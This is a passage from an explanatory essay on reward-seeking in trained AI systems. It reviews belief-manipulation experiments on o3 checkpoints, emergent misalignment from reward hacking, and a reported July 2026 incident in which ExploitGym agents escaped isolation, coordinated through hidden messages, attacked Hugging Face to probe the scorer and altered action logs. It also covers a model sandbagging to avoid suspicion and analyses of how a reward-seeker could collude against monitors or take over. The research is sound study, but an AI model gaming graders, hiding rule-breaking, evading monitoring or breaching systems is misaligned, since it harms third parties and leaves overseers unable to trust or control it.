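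Some agents without the reset also behaved in ways that lost them reward. When needs grew quickly, they spent the whole episode picking up the key and dropping it, which relieved one need while the other two rose. They earned about −0.94 on average, although they could have earned a positive total by solving the task.

Searching for a better reward may not prevent such problems. In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) had two search methods try 240 candidate rewards and select those that best helped agents learn. With one of the selected rewards, all 20 runs solved the key-and-door task. When he added a free reset, only 4 of 20 did. The search had never included a reset, so it could not have rejected the reward for this failure. Late in training, the agents with the reset pressed it on 7.9% of steps, again less often than random play.

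These results fit Turner's account better than the idea of an agent that maximizes reward. The reset gave the agents an easy reward early on, and they never learned the behaviour that gave more. The results also show how much a trained system can differ from the optimal agents in the formal models. But Metoyer's agents are tiny networks with no representation of graders or developers, so the results are weak evidence about how a system that could reason about its own training would behave.

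### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A language model has read about graders and rewards, so it could learn to use that knowledge. Its good behaviour can't show whether it does. If users press a reward button for good expense reports, an AI office assistant that wants to help will file the same report as one that wants the button pressed.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguish models that seek reward from models that want to serve their users. They change what a model believes about its grader and measure how much its behaviour depends on those beliefs. When a model learns that the grader prefers something other than what users want, a reward-seeker should switch to what the grader prefers, while a model that wants to serve its users should keep doing what they want.

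To make the model believe that the grader has a particular preference, the researchers used *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts that treat the preference as an ordinary fact, and the researchers train the model under study to predict the text. One example is a screencast script about how graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code. The researchers didn't simply state the preference in the prompt because many of the preferences they wanted to test are false and rather silly, so a model might not believe them. A capable model might also recognize the statement as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

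In a typical comparison, they proceed as follows:

1. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. They train another copy on documents with these preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.
4. They subtract the second copy's rate from the first copy's.

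If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its solutions and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer. They never describe how an AI responds, because the model might then just imitate that AI.

The researchers had first tried instilling one belief at a time, which didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and started writing comprehensions. Likewise, a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions may assume that users like them too. Teaching the model that graders and users disagree about comprehensions rules out that assumption.

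To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which was which every time. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between grader and users was 81 points. On the three other sets of tasks, the method didn't give the expected answer for the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they started.

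### Changes during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four possible sources of preferences: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. For each pair of sources, they tested three coding style choices, including whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.

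Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever other source the grader was set against. Gaps between the other sources changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the model had simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why. They found that none of the other explanations they considered accounted for the change, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or that they think for longer and so remember more of them.

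Coding style is convenient to measure, but choosing quotation marks to please a grader is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, and to get access it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

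| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A gap in percentage points can understate the effect when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers generally compare log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate. In log-odds, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2.

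The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore barely changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because reading so much about promises brought them to mind. The experiment shows that the late checkpoint would keep its word if it thought the grader rewarded that, even though it believed that the leadership wanted the opposite. It doesn't show that a belief about the grader made an honest model dishonest.

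In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered how the grader would score the attempt and noted that the unit tests would fail unless it finished the work. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user.

The pattern appeared again in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The beliefs made only a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint.

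Højmark and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to make models seek reward, because working out what the grader rewards earns high scores in almost any training environment, while a habit such as checking receipts helps in only a few. They also think ordinary retraining may not remove this tendency. Developers usually correct a bad habit by adding examples where it scores badly, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on the new examples too.

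### Models that had learned to hack

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two more models for testing. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, on programming tasks that counted as solved if the submitted code passed a set of tests. Both models learned to edit the tests.

A model could learn that trick without caring about graders in general, just as the office assistant could learn to write long reports without knowing about the button. To check whether the models had learned something broader, Højmark and colleagues gave them the same documents about coding style, which never mention editing tests. For comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

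Redwood had already reported that gpt-oss-120b seemed to learn to seek reward faster and talked about it more openly, which mildly supports the method. The documents also concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, so they may have been less relevant to Kimi K2.5. Across the other tasks and styles, the hackers mostly showed larger gaps than the original models, with some exceptions for Kimi K2.5. All of these were programming tasks, like the ones Redwood trained the models on, so they can't show whether the tendency extends to tasks like booking travel or writing reports.

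EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that models differ in how readily they generalize from one hack to another. The researchers trained models on examples of some exploits and tested them on different ones. GPT-OSS models hacked more on the new exploits whether or not anyone asked them to. Qwen models did so only when asked, so they seem to have become better at hacking without becoming more inclined to hack.

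### Limits of the belief experiments

The o3 checkpoints came from one training run and had no safety training, so their behaviour isn't that of the model OpenAI released. They are evidence of what reinforcement learning for capabilities can do by itself. These experiments don't show whether later safety training reverses the change or teaches the model to please a grader that checks for safety.

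The method also alters the model it studies. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but they didn't broadly compare the altered models with the originals on unrelated tasks. Models sometimes failed to recall what the documents said, especially in complicated settings, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its beliefs as intended. Each reported rate comes from a single altered copy. When the researchers repeated one comparison five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, the final rates were all between 82% and 86%, which is reassuring, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

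Models that recognize a test are another problem. When the researchers did state preferences in the prompt, one model chose the users' side because it expected graders to reward that choice. Judged by its answer alone, it would have seemed loyal to users. Teaching beliefs through documents is meant to prevent this, and the researchers found no clear cases in which a model doubted what it had learned. They aren't sure this will hold for more capable models, which might notice that someone has changed their beliefs.

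The method doesn't separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, which is its most important limit for Yudkowsky's argument. A system that wants approval for its own sake and a schemer would both follow the grader and produce a large gap. Højmark and colleagues also count a system as reward-seeking if it tries to satisfy an evaluator or a monitor outside training, so a large gap is not evidence that the system wants the reward number in the log.

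The results therefore support a weaker version of premise 1, that reinforcement learning can make a language model more inclined to work out what its grader rewards and to do it against its developers' wishes. That is evidence against concluding from Turner's essay that reward would stay irrelevant to what trained systems pursue, but it fits the mechanism he described quite well. If thinking about what the grader will check often came before a high score, training would strengthen that habit like any other. The experiments can't show whether the habit has become a goal that would guide the system in situations unlike its training, such as one where it could take over the grader.

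### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Some researchers have asked whether training models on tasks they can game leads to worse behavior elsewhere. According to Metoyer, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained this way may go on to tamper with their own reward.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic followed in 2025 with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Emergent misalignment" means that training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. The researchers used programming environments from Anthropic's own training and made sure the model knew ways to cheat in them, either from its prompt or from synthetic documents. After the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, they gave it six evaluations that had little to do with passing programming tests. It misbehaved on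 these too, for example by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to be aligned.

Outsiders couldn't check this directly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and programming-contest problems, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they described the cheats in the prompt and instructed the model not to use them. In another, they trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats before reinforcement learning began.

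All four models learned to cheat in most runs of the prompted version. In the document version, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table shows some of the worst prompted runs and every document run in which the model learned to cheat. The overall score combines all six tests.

| Source of the cheats | Model | Overall score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
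|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Results could differ greatly between two runs of the same model, and much of the effect came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the cheats disabled. In the document version, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than the model trained without cheats. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because the model trained without cheats had also started to misbehave slightly more.

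Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues also found that in two of the four models, reading the documents raised the overall score before any reinforcement learning. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. When they accidentally combined the prompt with the documents, they saw their most extreme individual examples of misbehaviour, but GPT-OSS 120B scored better than its comparison model.

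These results aren't further evidence for premise 1, because framing a colleague has no obvious connection with getting a high score. A model that does it may have learned something about its own character, for instance that it is the sort of assistant that does forbidden things. Such a model could also be dangerous, but it need not want reward, so it isn't the kind of system Yudkowsky's argument is about.

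### Giving permission to cheat during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider misbehaviour by preventing the cheating, by using more varied safety training, and by *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include text that invites the cheating or presents it as acceptable. Developers leave this text out when people use the model.

The model is meant to learn to connect cheating with that text. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the normal range of prompts. If the office assistant's training instructions said that invented figures were fine for this exercise, inventing them would no longer mean disobeying the company. Højmark and colleagues similarly say the method helps by reducing the conflict between what the developers appear to want and what the grader rewards.

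The method had a very large effect in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where two Qwen models had to combine given numbers into a sum and could cheat by changing the program that checked it. The models cheated almost every time during training, when their prompts included a line about the loophole. When the researchers removed the line for testing, cheating almost disappeared. They concluded that the behaviour depended on the prompt and had not become deeply ingrained.

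The models can still cheat, however, and they behave well only when nothing triggers their misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, warn that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. A model may then behave well on ordinary test questions and badly when a real request happens to resemble its training prompts. Inoculation also leaves the model earning its reward by exploiting the grader. It may stop the model from concluding that it is a bad assistant, but the model may still have learned to look for whatever scores well.

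## Behaviour of frontier models in training and testing

Højmark and colleagues controlled what their models believed about the grader, then measured what the models did. Developers and outside evaluators have also seen models direct their efforts at a grader without anyone trying to make them do so. Most of these models are newer and more capable than o3, but nobody controlled the conditions, so it is harder to tell why the models acted as they did.

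### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent gets a target program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the *flag*. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

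The isolation failed. Two staff members of METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service for installing software, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. In its technical report, OpenAI confirmed that agents ran commands on the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended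 to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because the weakness they had to use gave them no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators hadn't intended this. OpenAI found that the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

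Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check a record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to get past this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. They tried to replace their targets with easier ones, alter the records of their actions and interfere with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

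### What the agents were after

METR used an AI classifier to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
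| See what turns up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the classifier labelled about 60% as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records. These motives overlap, since an agent might read records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them.

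METR did not have time to check the labels closely. For the analysis, it also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The difference matters for premise 1, that the system wants exactly a high reward signal. An agent looking for a solution may just want a correct answer to hand in, while an agent that already has the answer and wants to know how the scorer will judge it is targeting the grader. METR's account fits the situation better, because the agents already knew how to calculate the flag and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

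The agents' mistake about the scorer also makes the case unusually informative. The real scorer would have accepted the calculated flag, but they kept working because they imagined a stricter one. Their behaviour therefore seems to have depended on a belief about the grader, which is how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking. But there was no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks and believed nobody would read the record.

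In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Fortune (2026) had suggested in late July, before METR published its findings, that the agents were just completing a task and may not have considered it cheating. Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed as social engineering a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, but the attack continued. METR's scan of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

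At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small tests. They reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. A scan for attempts to hide from people found only rare and weak examples. If the scan was reliable, this behaviour is more consistent with an agent focused on its score than with a schemer, which would have had more reason to worry about the people who could retrain it.

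### Agents that gave up their own score

Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as reward-seeking. The agents could learn what the scorer did only if one of them submitted its work, and that agent then stopped running and could not use anything the others learned. Other experiments risked permanently breaking an agent's target. Agents volunteered for both, sometimes under pressure from the rest. One that still had a large budget was reluctant, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

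That agent had already seen the calculated flag and believed the scorer would fail it for this, so it thought it had little to lose. Another agent, which thought it could still pass, had prepared an experiment for the group but deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Agents therefore took their own scores into account. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to help the others, even when helping would not hurt that score, unless it expected something in return, and METR saw very few explicit trades.

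OpenAI has a plausible explanation for the helpfulness. It trains its models to divide up work and share information through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the improvised message board. METR adds that agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. If so, each agent was doing several things that training had encouraged, of which getting a good score was only one.

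OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. It later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The behaviour depends heavily on the setting, so the rate in one test is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere.

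OpenAI missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and in late June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop it.

### Did the agents learn this from rewarded cheating?

A model that cheats in use did not necessarily learn to do so because cheating was rewarded in training. Byrnes made this point when people described o3's lying and cheating as reward hacking, a term he uses only when a system is earning reward in reinforcement learning. If a customer asks o3 to debug some code and it deletes the tests instead, no reward signal is involved, so this isn't reward hacking in his sense.

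The cheating might still come from reward hacking in training, but Byrnes pointed out that outsiders did not know whether o3 had ever earned reward that way. OpenAI might have used training tasks on which cheating was impossible. These could have taught the model to pursue results ruthlessly, and it might then have lied and cheated once it had the opportunity. If so, closing loopholes in the training tasks would not solve the problem. Someone who replied to Byrnes suggested that training could also encourage confident guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing earns more reward on average because a guess is sometimes right.

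Byrnes became more sympathetic to the reward-hacking explanation after others showed him what the developers had written. Anthropic had attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to write code that only passes the tests to reward hacking in training, and OpenAI had suggested something similar about its own models. He still wanted people to state this as a hypothesis instead of naming the behaviour after it.

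There is now some evidence from the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent gained full control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI searched old training records and found that cheating and this kind of probing both became more common over runs that contributed to the model.

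So this model did sometimes earn reward by cheating, whereas Byrnes said nobody knew whether o3 had. The records don't show how much this contributed to the attack. To find out, someone would have to compare the model with one trained without those rewards. The agent that changed the time on the post produced exactly the result it had been asked for, so it may have learned from the reward to get results by any means as much as to please a grader. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

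### A perfect score that would look suspicious

Anthropic has reported two cases in which a model's written reasoning referred to being checked or graded. Højmark and colleagues take the first from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the company tested the model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Overview*, a summary of the card, adds that the model had used the leaked answers to train unfairly accurate models of its own. It lists the incident as the only case of apparent deliberate underperformance that Anthropic found.

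This model gave up part of its score to make detection less likely, much as the office assistant might rig its reward button only some of the time. A system that wanted the highest possible score and ignored the risk of detection would have submitted the perfect solution. The model's behaviour is consistent with reward-seeking, but a schemer would also want to avoid attention. The model may also have been imitating people, since human cheats sometimes add a few mistakes to avoid being caught. A single case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

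The second case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Højmark and colleagues report that, without any prompt to think about graders, snapshots of the model from early in training speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check, then adapted their answers to satisfy it.

This is more direct evidence of reward-seeking, because the model wrote about a grader and changed its work accordingly. But its reason may have been more innocent. Training tasks often leave out details, and a model may ask what a grader would check in order to work out what the task requires, much as a student might look at the marking scheme to find out what an essay question means. The two explanations imply different behaviour only if the model discovers that the grader checks something the user doesn't want, and speculation about a hypothetical grader doesn't show what the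 model would do then.

A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, and that its written reasoning may not match what it finally does. On their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. *Overview* reports that Anthropic examined Mythos's internal workings and found reasoning about graders that never appeared in its written text. Counting how often a model mentions its grader could therefore miss a good deal of grader-directed behaviour.

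### How cheating distorts a measurement

Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had wanted to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

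METR counted it as cheating when the model did better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task did not allow. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
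|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon can depend heavily on how it counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above a day. If METR discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly a day. Estimates far beyond a day also require METR to extrapolate past its longest tasks.

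METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A developer who looked only at the scores could have credited the model with more than 20 times the time horizon that METR's usual rule gives. This ordinary test illustrates premise 2, that a signal can be high without the intended result. It provides less evidence about premise 1, because METR was measuring ability rather than motive and believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

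METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and hiding misconduct and had told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. The July attack on Hugging Face weakens the case that OpenAI would notice something worse. Agents carried out the attack from July 11 to 13, many of them reasoning openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19.

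### Wanting the score or wanting to finish the task

Suppose three agents receive the same impossible ExploitGym task. The first wants to retrieve the flag as instructed, so it reports that this can't be done. The second wants the flag by any route, so it submits a flag it calculated. The third wants the scorer to pass it, so it tries to hide how it got the flag. The agents on the message board mostly behaved like the third.

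That does not settle the matter in favour of reward-seeking, because "finish the task" can mean more than one thing. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other approach, so it could reasonably conclude that the task was finished only when the scorer marked it as passed. It would then try to fool the scorer even if it had no general interest in graders and had never thought about reward in training. ExploitGym was also an evaluation, so the agents were seeking a pass from its scorer rather than the reward signal that Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI wants.

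An agent that wants the scorer's approval and one that wants to finish the task would behave differently if the scorer approved of something that plainly wasn't the task, such as a blank page, or if the agent knew that nobody would score its work. Evaluations rarely include either situation, because their designers want a scorer that rewards finishing the task. More results from ordinary evaluations don't help much in telling the two motives apart, since either motive would produce them.

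Researchers can separate the motives by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. This requires access to the model, but after the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model responsible for most of it, and METR was never able to question that model.

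## Whether a reward-seeker would take over, and proposals to make one safe

Even if researchers could show that a model wants its grader's approval, they would still have to determine whether securing a high reward harms people (premise 4). Without that premise, the argument gives reason to expect a lot of cheating but no deaths.

### An agent that already has its button

An agent in control of its own reward button seems to have everything it wants. Suppose the office assistant has taken its button and taped it down. It now needs enough electricity to run itself and the button, and nothing else that people own. If it thinks people might interfere, it could load itself, the button and a large battery onto a spacecraft and leave for intergalactic space. Nobody else wants the button, so people wouldn't have much reason to follow. Killing everyone to protect it seems risky and likely to take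 a lot of resources.

The usual reply is that the assistant could still lose the button. People who have built one superintelligent AI can build another, and the new one might try to take the first one's energy. A battery also runs down. An agent that wants as many button presses as possible can always use more energy, so it would rather have a galaxy's supply than a battery's.

Even when an agent has rivals, hiding from them may be a better plan than attacking them. The agent has to compare its chance of losing the button if it hides with its chance if it fights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it hides and 1 in 10 if it fights, so it hides. For a far more capable agent, the risk of fighting might fall to 1 in a million while the risk of hiding stays the same, because that risk depends on what people build after the agent has left. In that case the agent fights.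 But a more capable agent should also be better at hiding, and nobody knows which risk would fall faster.

The point about energy depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants the log to show a 1 for the current job is satisfied once the 1 appears. An agent that wants as many 1s as possible, or wants to be as certain as possible of keeping what it has, can always use more energy. So the objection applies to some reward-seekers but not to the one Yudkowsky describes, which wants control of its button "forever after".

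### Why a reward-seeker may be safer than a schemer

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen gives reasons why a reward-seeker might or might not take over, and warns that much of this is speculation. He compares fitness-seekers, a broader category that includes reward-seekers, with schemers, whose copies all work towards one long-term goal.

Satisfying a reward-seeker often takes few resources. The office assistant wants a 1 in the log, and the company can easily put one there. But the company has no acceptable way to satisfy a schemer that wants to run the world.

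A reward-seeker is also selfish. Each copy cares only about the reward for its own episode, so it would report another copy if doing so earned it reward. Developers could therefore use one copy to monitor another. This stops working once the monitored copy can misbehave in ways the developers wouldn't recognize even if someone pointed them out, because the monitor would then expect no reward for reporting them. The monitored copy might also promise to reward the monitor after a takeover.

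Finally, developers are likely to notice a reward-seeker early. It cares only about the current episode, so it can't wait years for a better opportunity, and it may not mind if somebody catches it afterwards. Mallen suggests an *honest test*, in which developers put the model in an isolated container, truthfully offer it full control over its own training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers may then refuse to deploy it. But the model has to believe the offer, and one that has been through many deceptive tests has good reason to doubt it.

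These advantages are smaller for other kinds of fitness-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an *influence-seeker*, which wants to be the AI that does the work after training and would give up reward to achieve that.

| | Reward-seeker | Influence-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants | High reward | A role in deployment | A long-term goal that requires power |
| How far ahead it looks | The current episode | Through deployment | Decades or more |
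| What it does in an honest test | Takes the reward, if it believes the offer | Hides its motive | Hides its motive |
| What it does when monitoring a copy of itself | Usually reports misbehaviour | May stay silent, so that developers don't withdraw both | Has a reason to stay silent |

These types are idealized, and Mallen expects real models to have mixed motives. A small amount of long-term ambition would probably not stop a reward-seeker from taking the reward in an honest test. But that ambition could lead the model to weaken the safety of future models, since it might be able to do so with little risk to its current reward.

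### Why the length of an episode matters

A reward-seeker that cares about one episode can gain from a takeover only if the takeover finishes before the episode ends. If developers reward a model each time it builds one training environment, the model has little chance of overpowering humanity within an episode. If it regards its whole deployment as one long episode, it could gain from a takeover. The invented figures for the assistant's horizon gave the same result, because seizing the signal used up most of a short horizon.

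An episode covers everything that contributes to one reward, so it may not match a single conversation. If a model writes some code and later receives a separate reward for finding the mistakes in it, the review is a new episode, and the reviewer has no stake in the code's success. Several conversations that contribute to one shared reward form a single episode.

The model could also care about something smaller than an episode. Many training algorithms reinforce an action at time *t* according to its *return*, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

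*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return. A model that cares about the return on its current action then behaves just like one that cares about the episode's reward, so training can't select between them. But the first model would find it harder to take over, because a takeover requires many actions, and the model would have to rely on later actions chosen for a different goal.

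Mallen is not much reassured by this. Once one action gained control of the reward, the AI could reward all the other actions that had helped. It would already have what it wanted, so it would have no selfish reason to do this, but it would give up almost nothing by doing it. If it cared even slightly about the other actions, or tended to keep bargains that were easy to keep, that might be enough to make the promise of reward credible. The same argument applies to separate copies of a model.

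Developers can limit the danger by assigning smaller jobs, such as improving one part of the training process on a fixed budget instead of advancing AI in general. Dividing the work this way makes coordination worse, much as in a large bureaucracy. Commercial pressure also encourages larger jobs, because companies want AIs that can run long projects. If developers keep training a model while it works, and score each action by its contribution to the whole project, the model may come to treat the project as its episode.

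### Four ways people could still lose control

Mallen thinks a reward-seeker could contribute to a catastrophe long before it could seize power. Developers increasingly hand research over to AI, including safety research. A reward-seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check, so its work may look good without being good. He calls this *Potemkin work*. He expects safety research to suffer most, because it is hard to check whether a plan for controlling a future AI would work, whereas developers can run a new training method and see if benchmark scores go up. AI progress might therefore speed up while safety work only appears to keep pace.

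A model that does poor safety research isn't necessarily seeking reward. It may just be bad at the work because it got little useful feedback on it in training. A reward-seeker may even be easier to improve. If developers find a better way to grade safety research, a reward-seeker only needs to learn what they now reward, and it can work out how to earn that reward.

A reward-seeker's goals may also drift. "Get a high reward" is a clear aim during training, but after deployment there may be no reward at all. The model might then act as if it were still in training, fall back on its other motives, or start thinking about what it really wants, with unpredictable results. An ambitious long-term goal could spread from a single copy. Unlike a copy that wants only its current reward, that copy would have a reason to recruit others through shared memory files, chat channels or code. Mallen considers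 this the most plausible way for AIs inside a company to directly cause a catastrophe in the near term, though he thinks every such way is implausible for now. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can spread a plan to hundreds of others by leaving messages, but METR's labels for their motives include no long-term ambition.

Because a reward-seeker is easy to satisfy, others besides its developers can also win its help. A thief, a foreign government or a more ambitious AI could promise it a high reward, and would probably keep the promise, since doing so takes very few resources. Mallen also suggests, though he is quite uncertain, that the model might guess who will hold power in the future and expect them to reward whoever helped them. It might then work for them without ever receiving a message.

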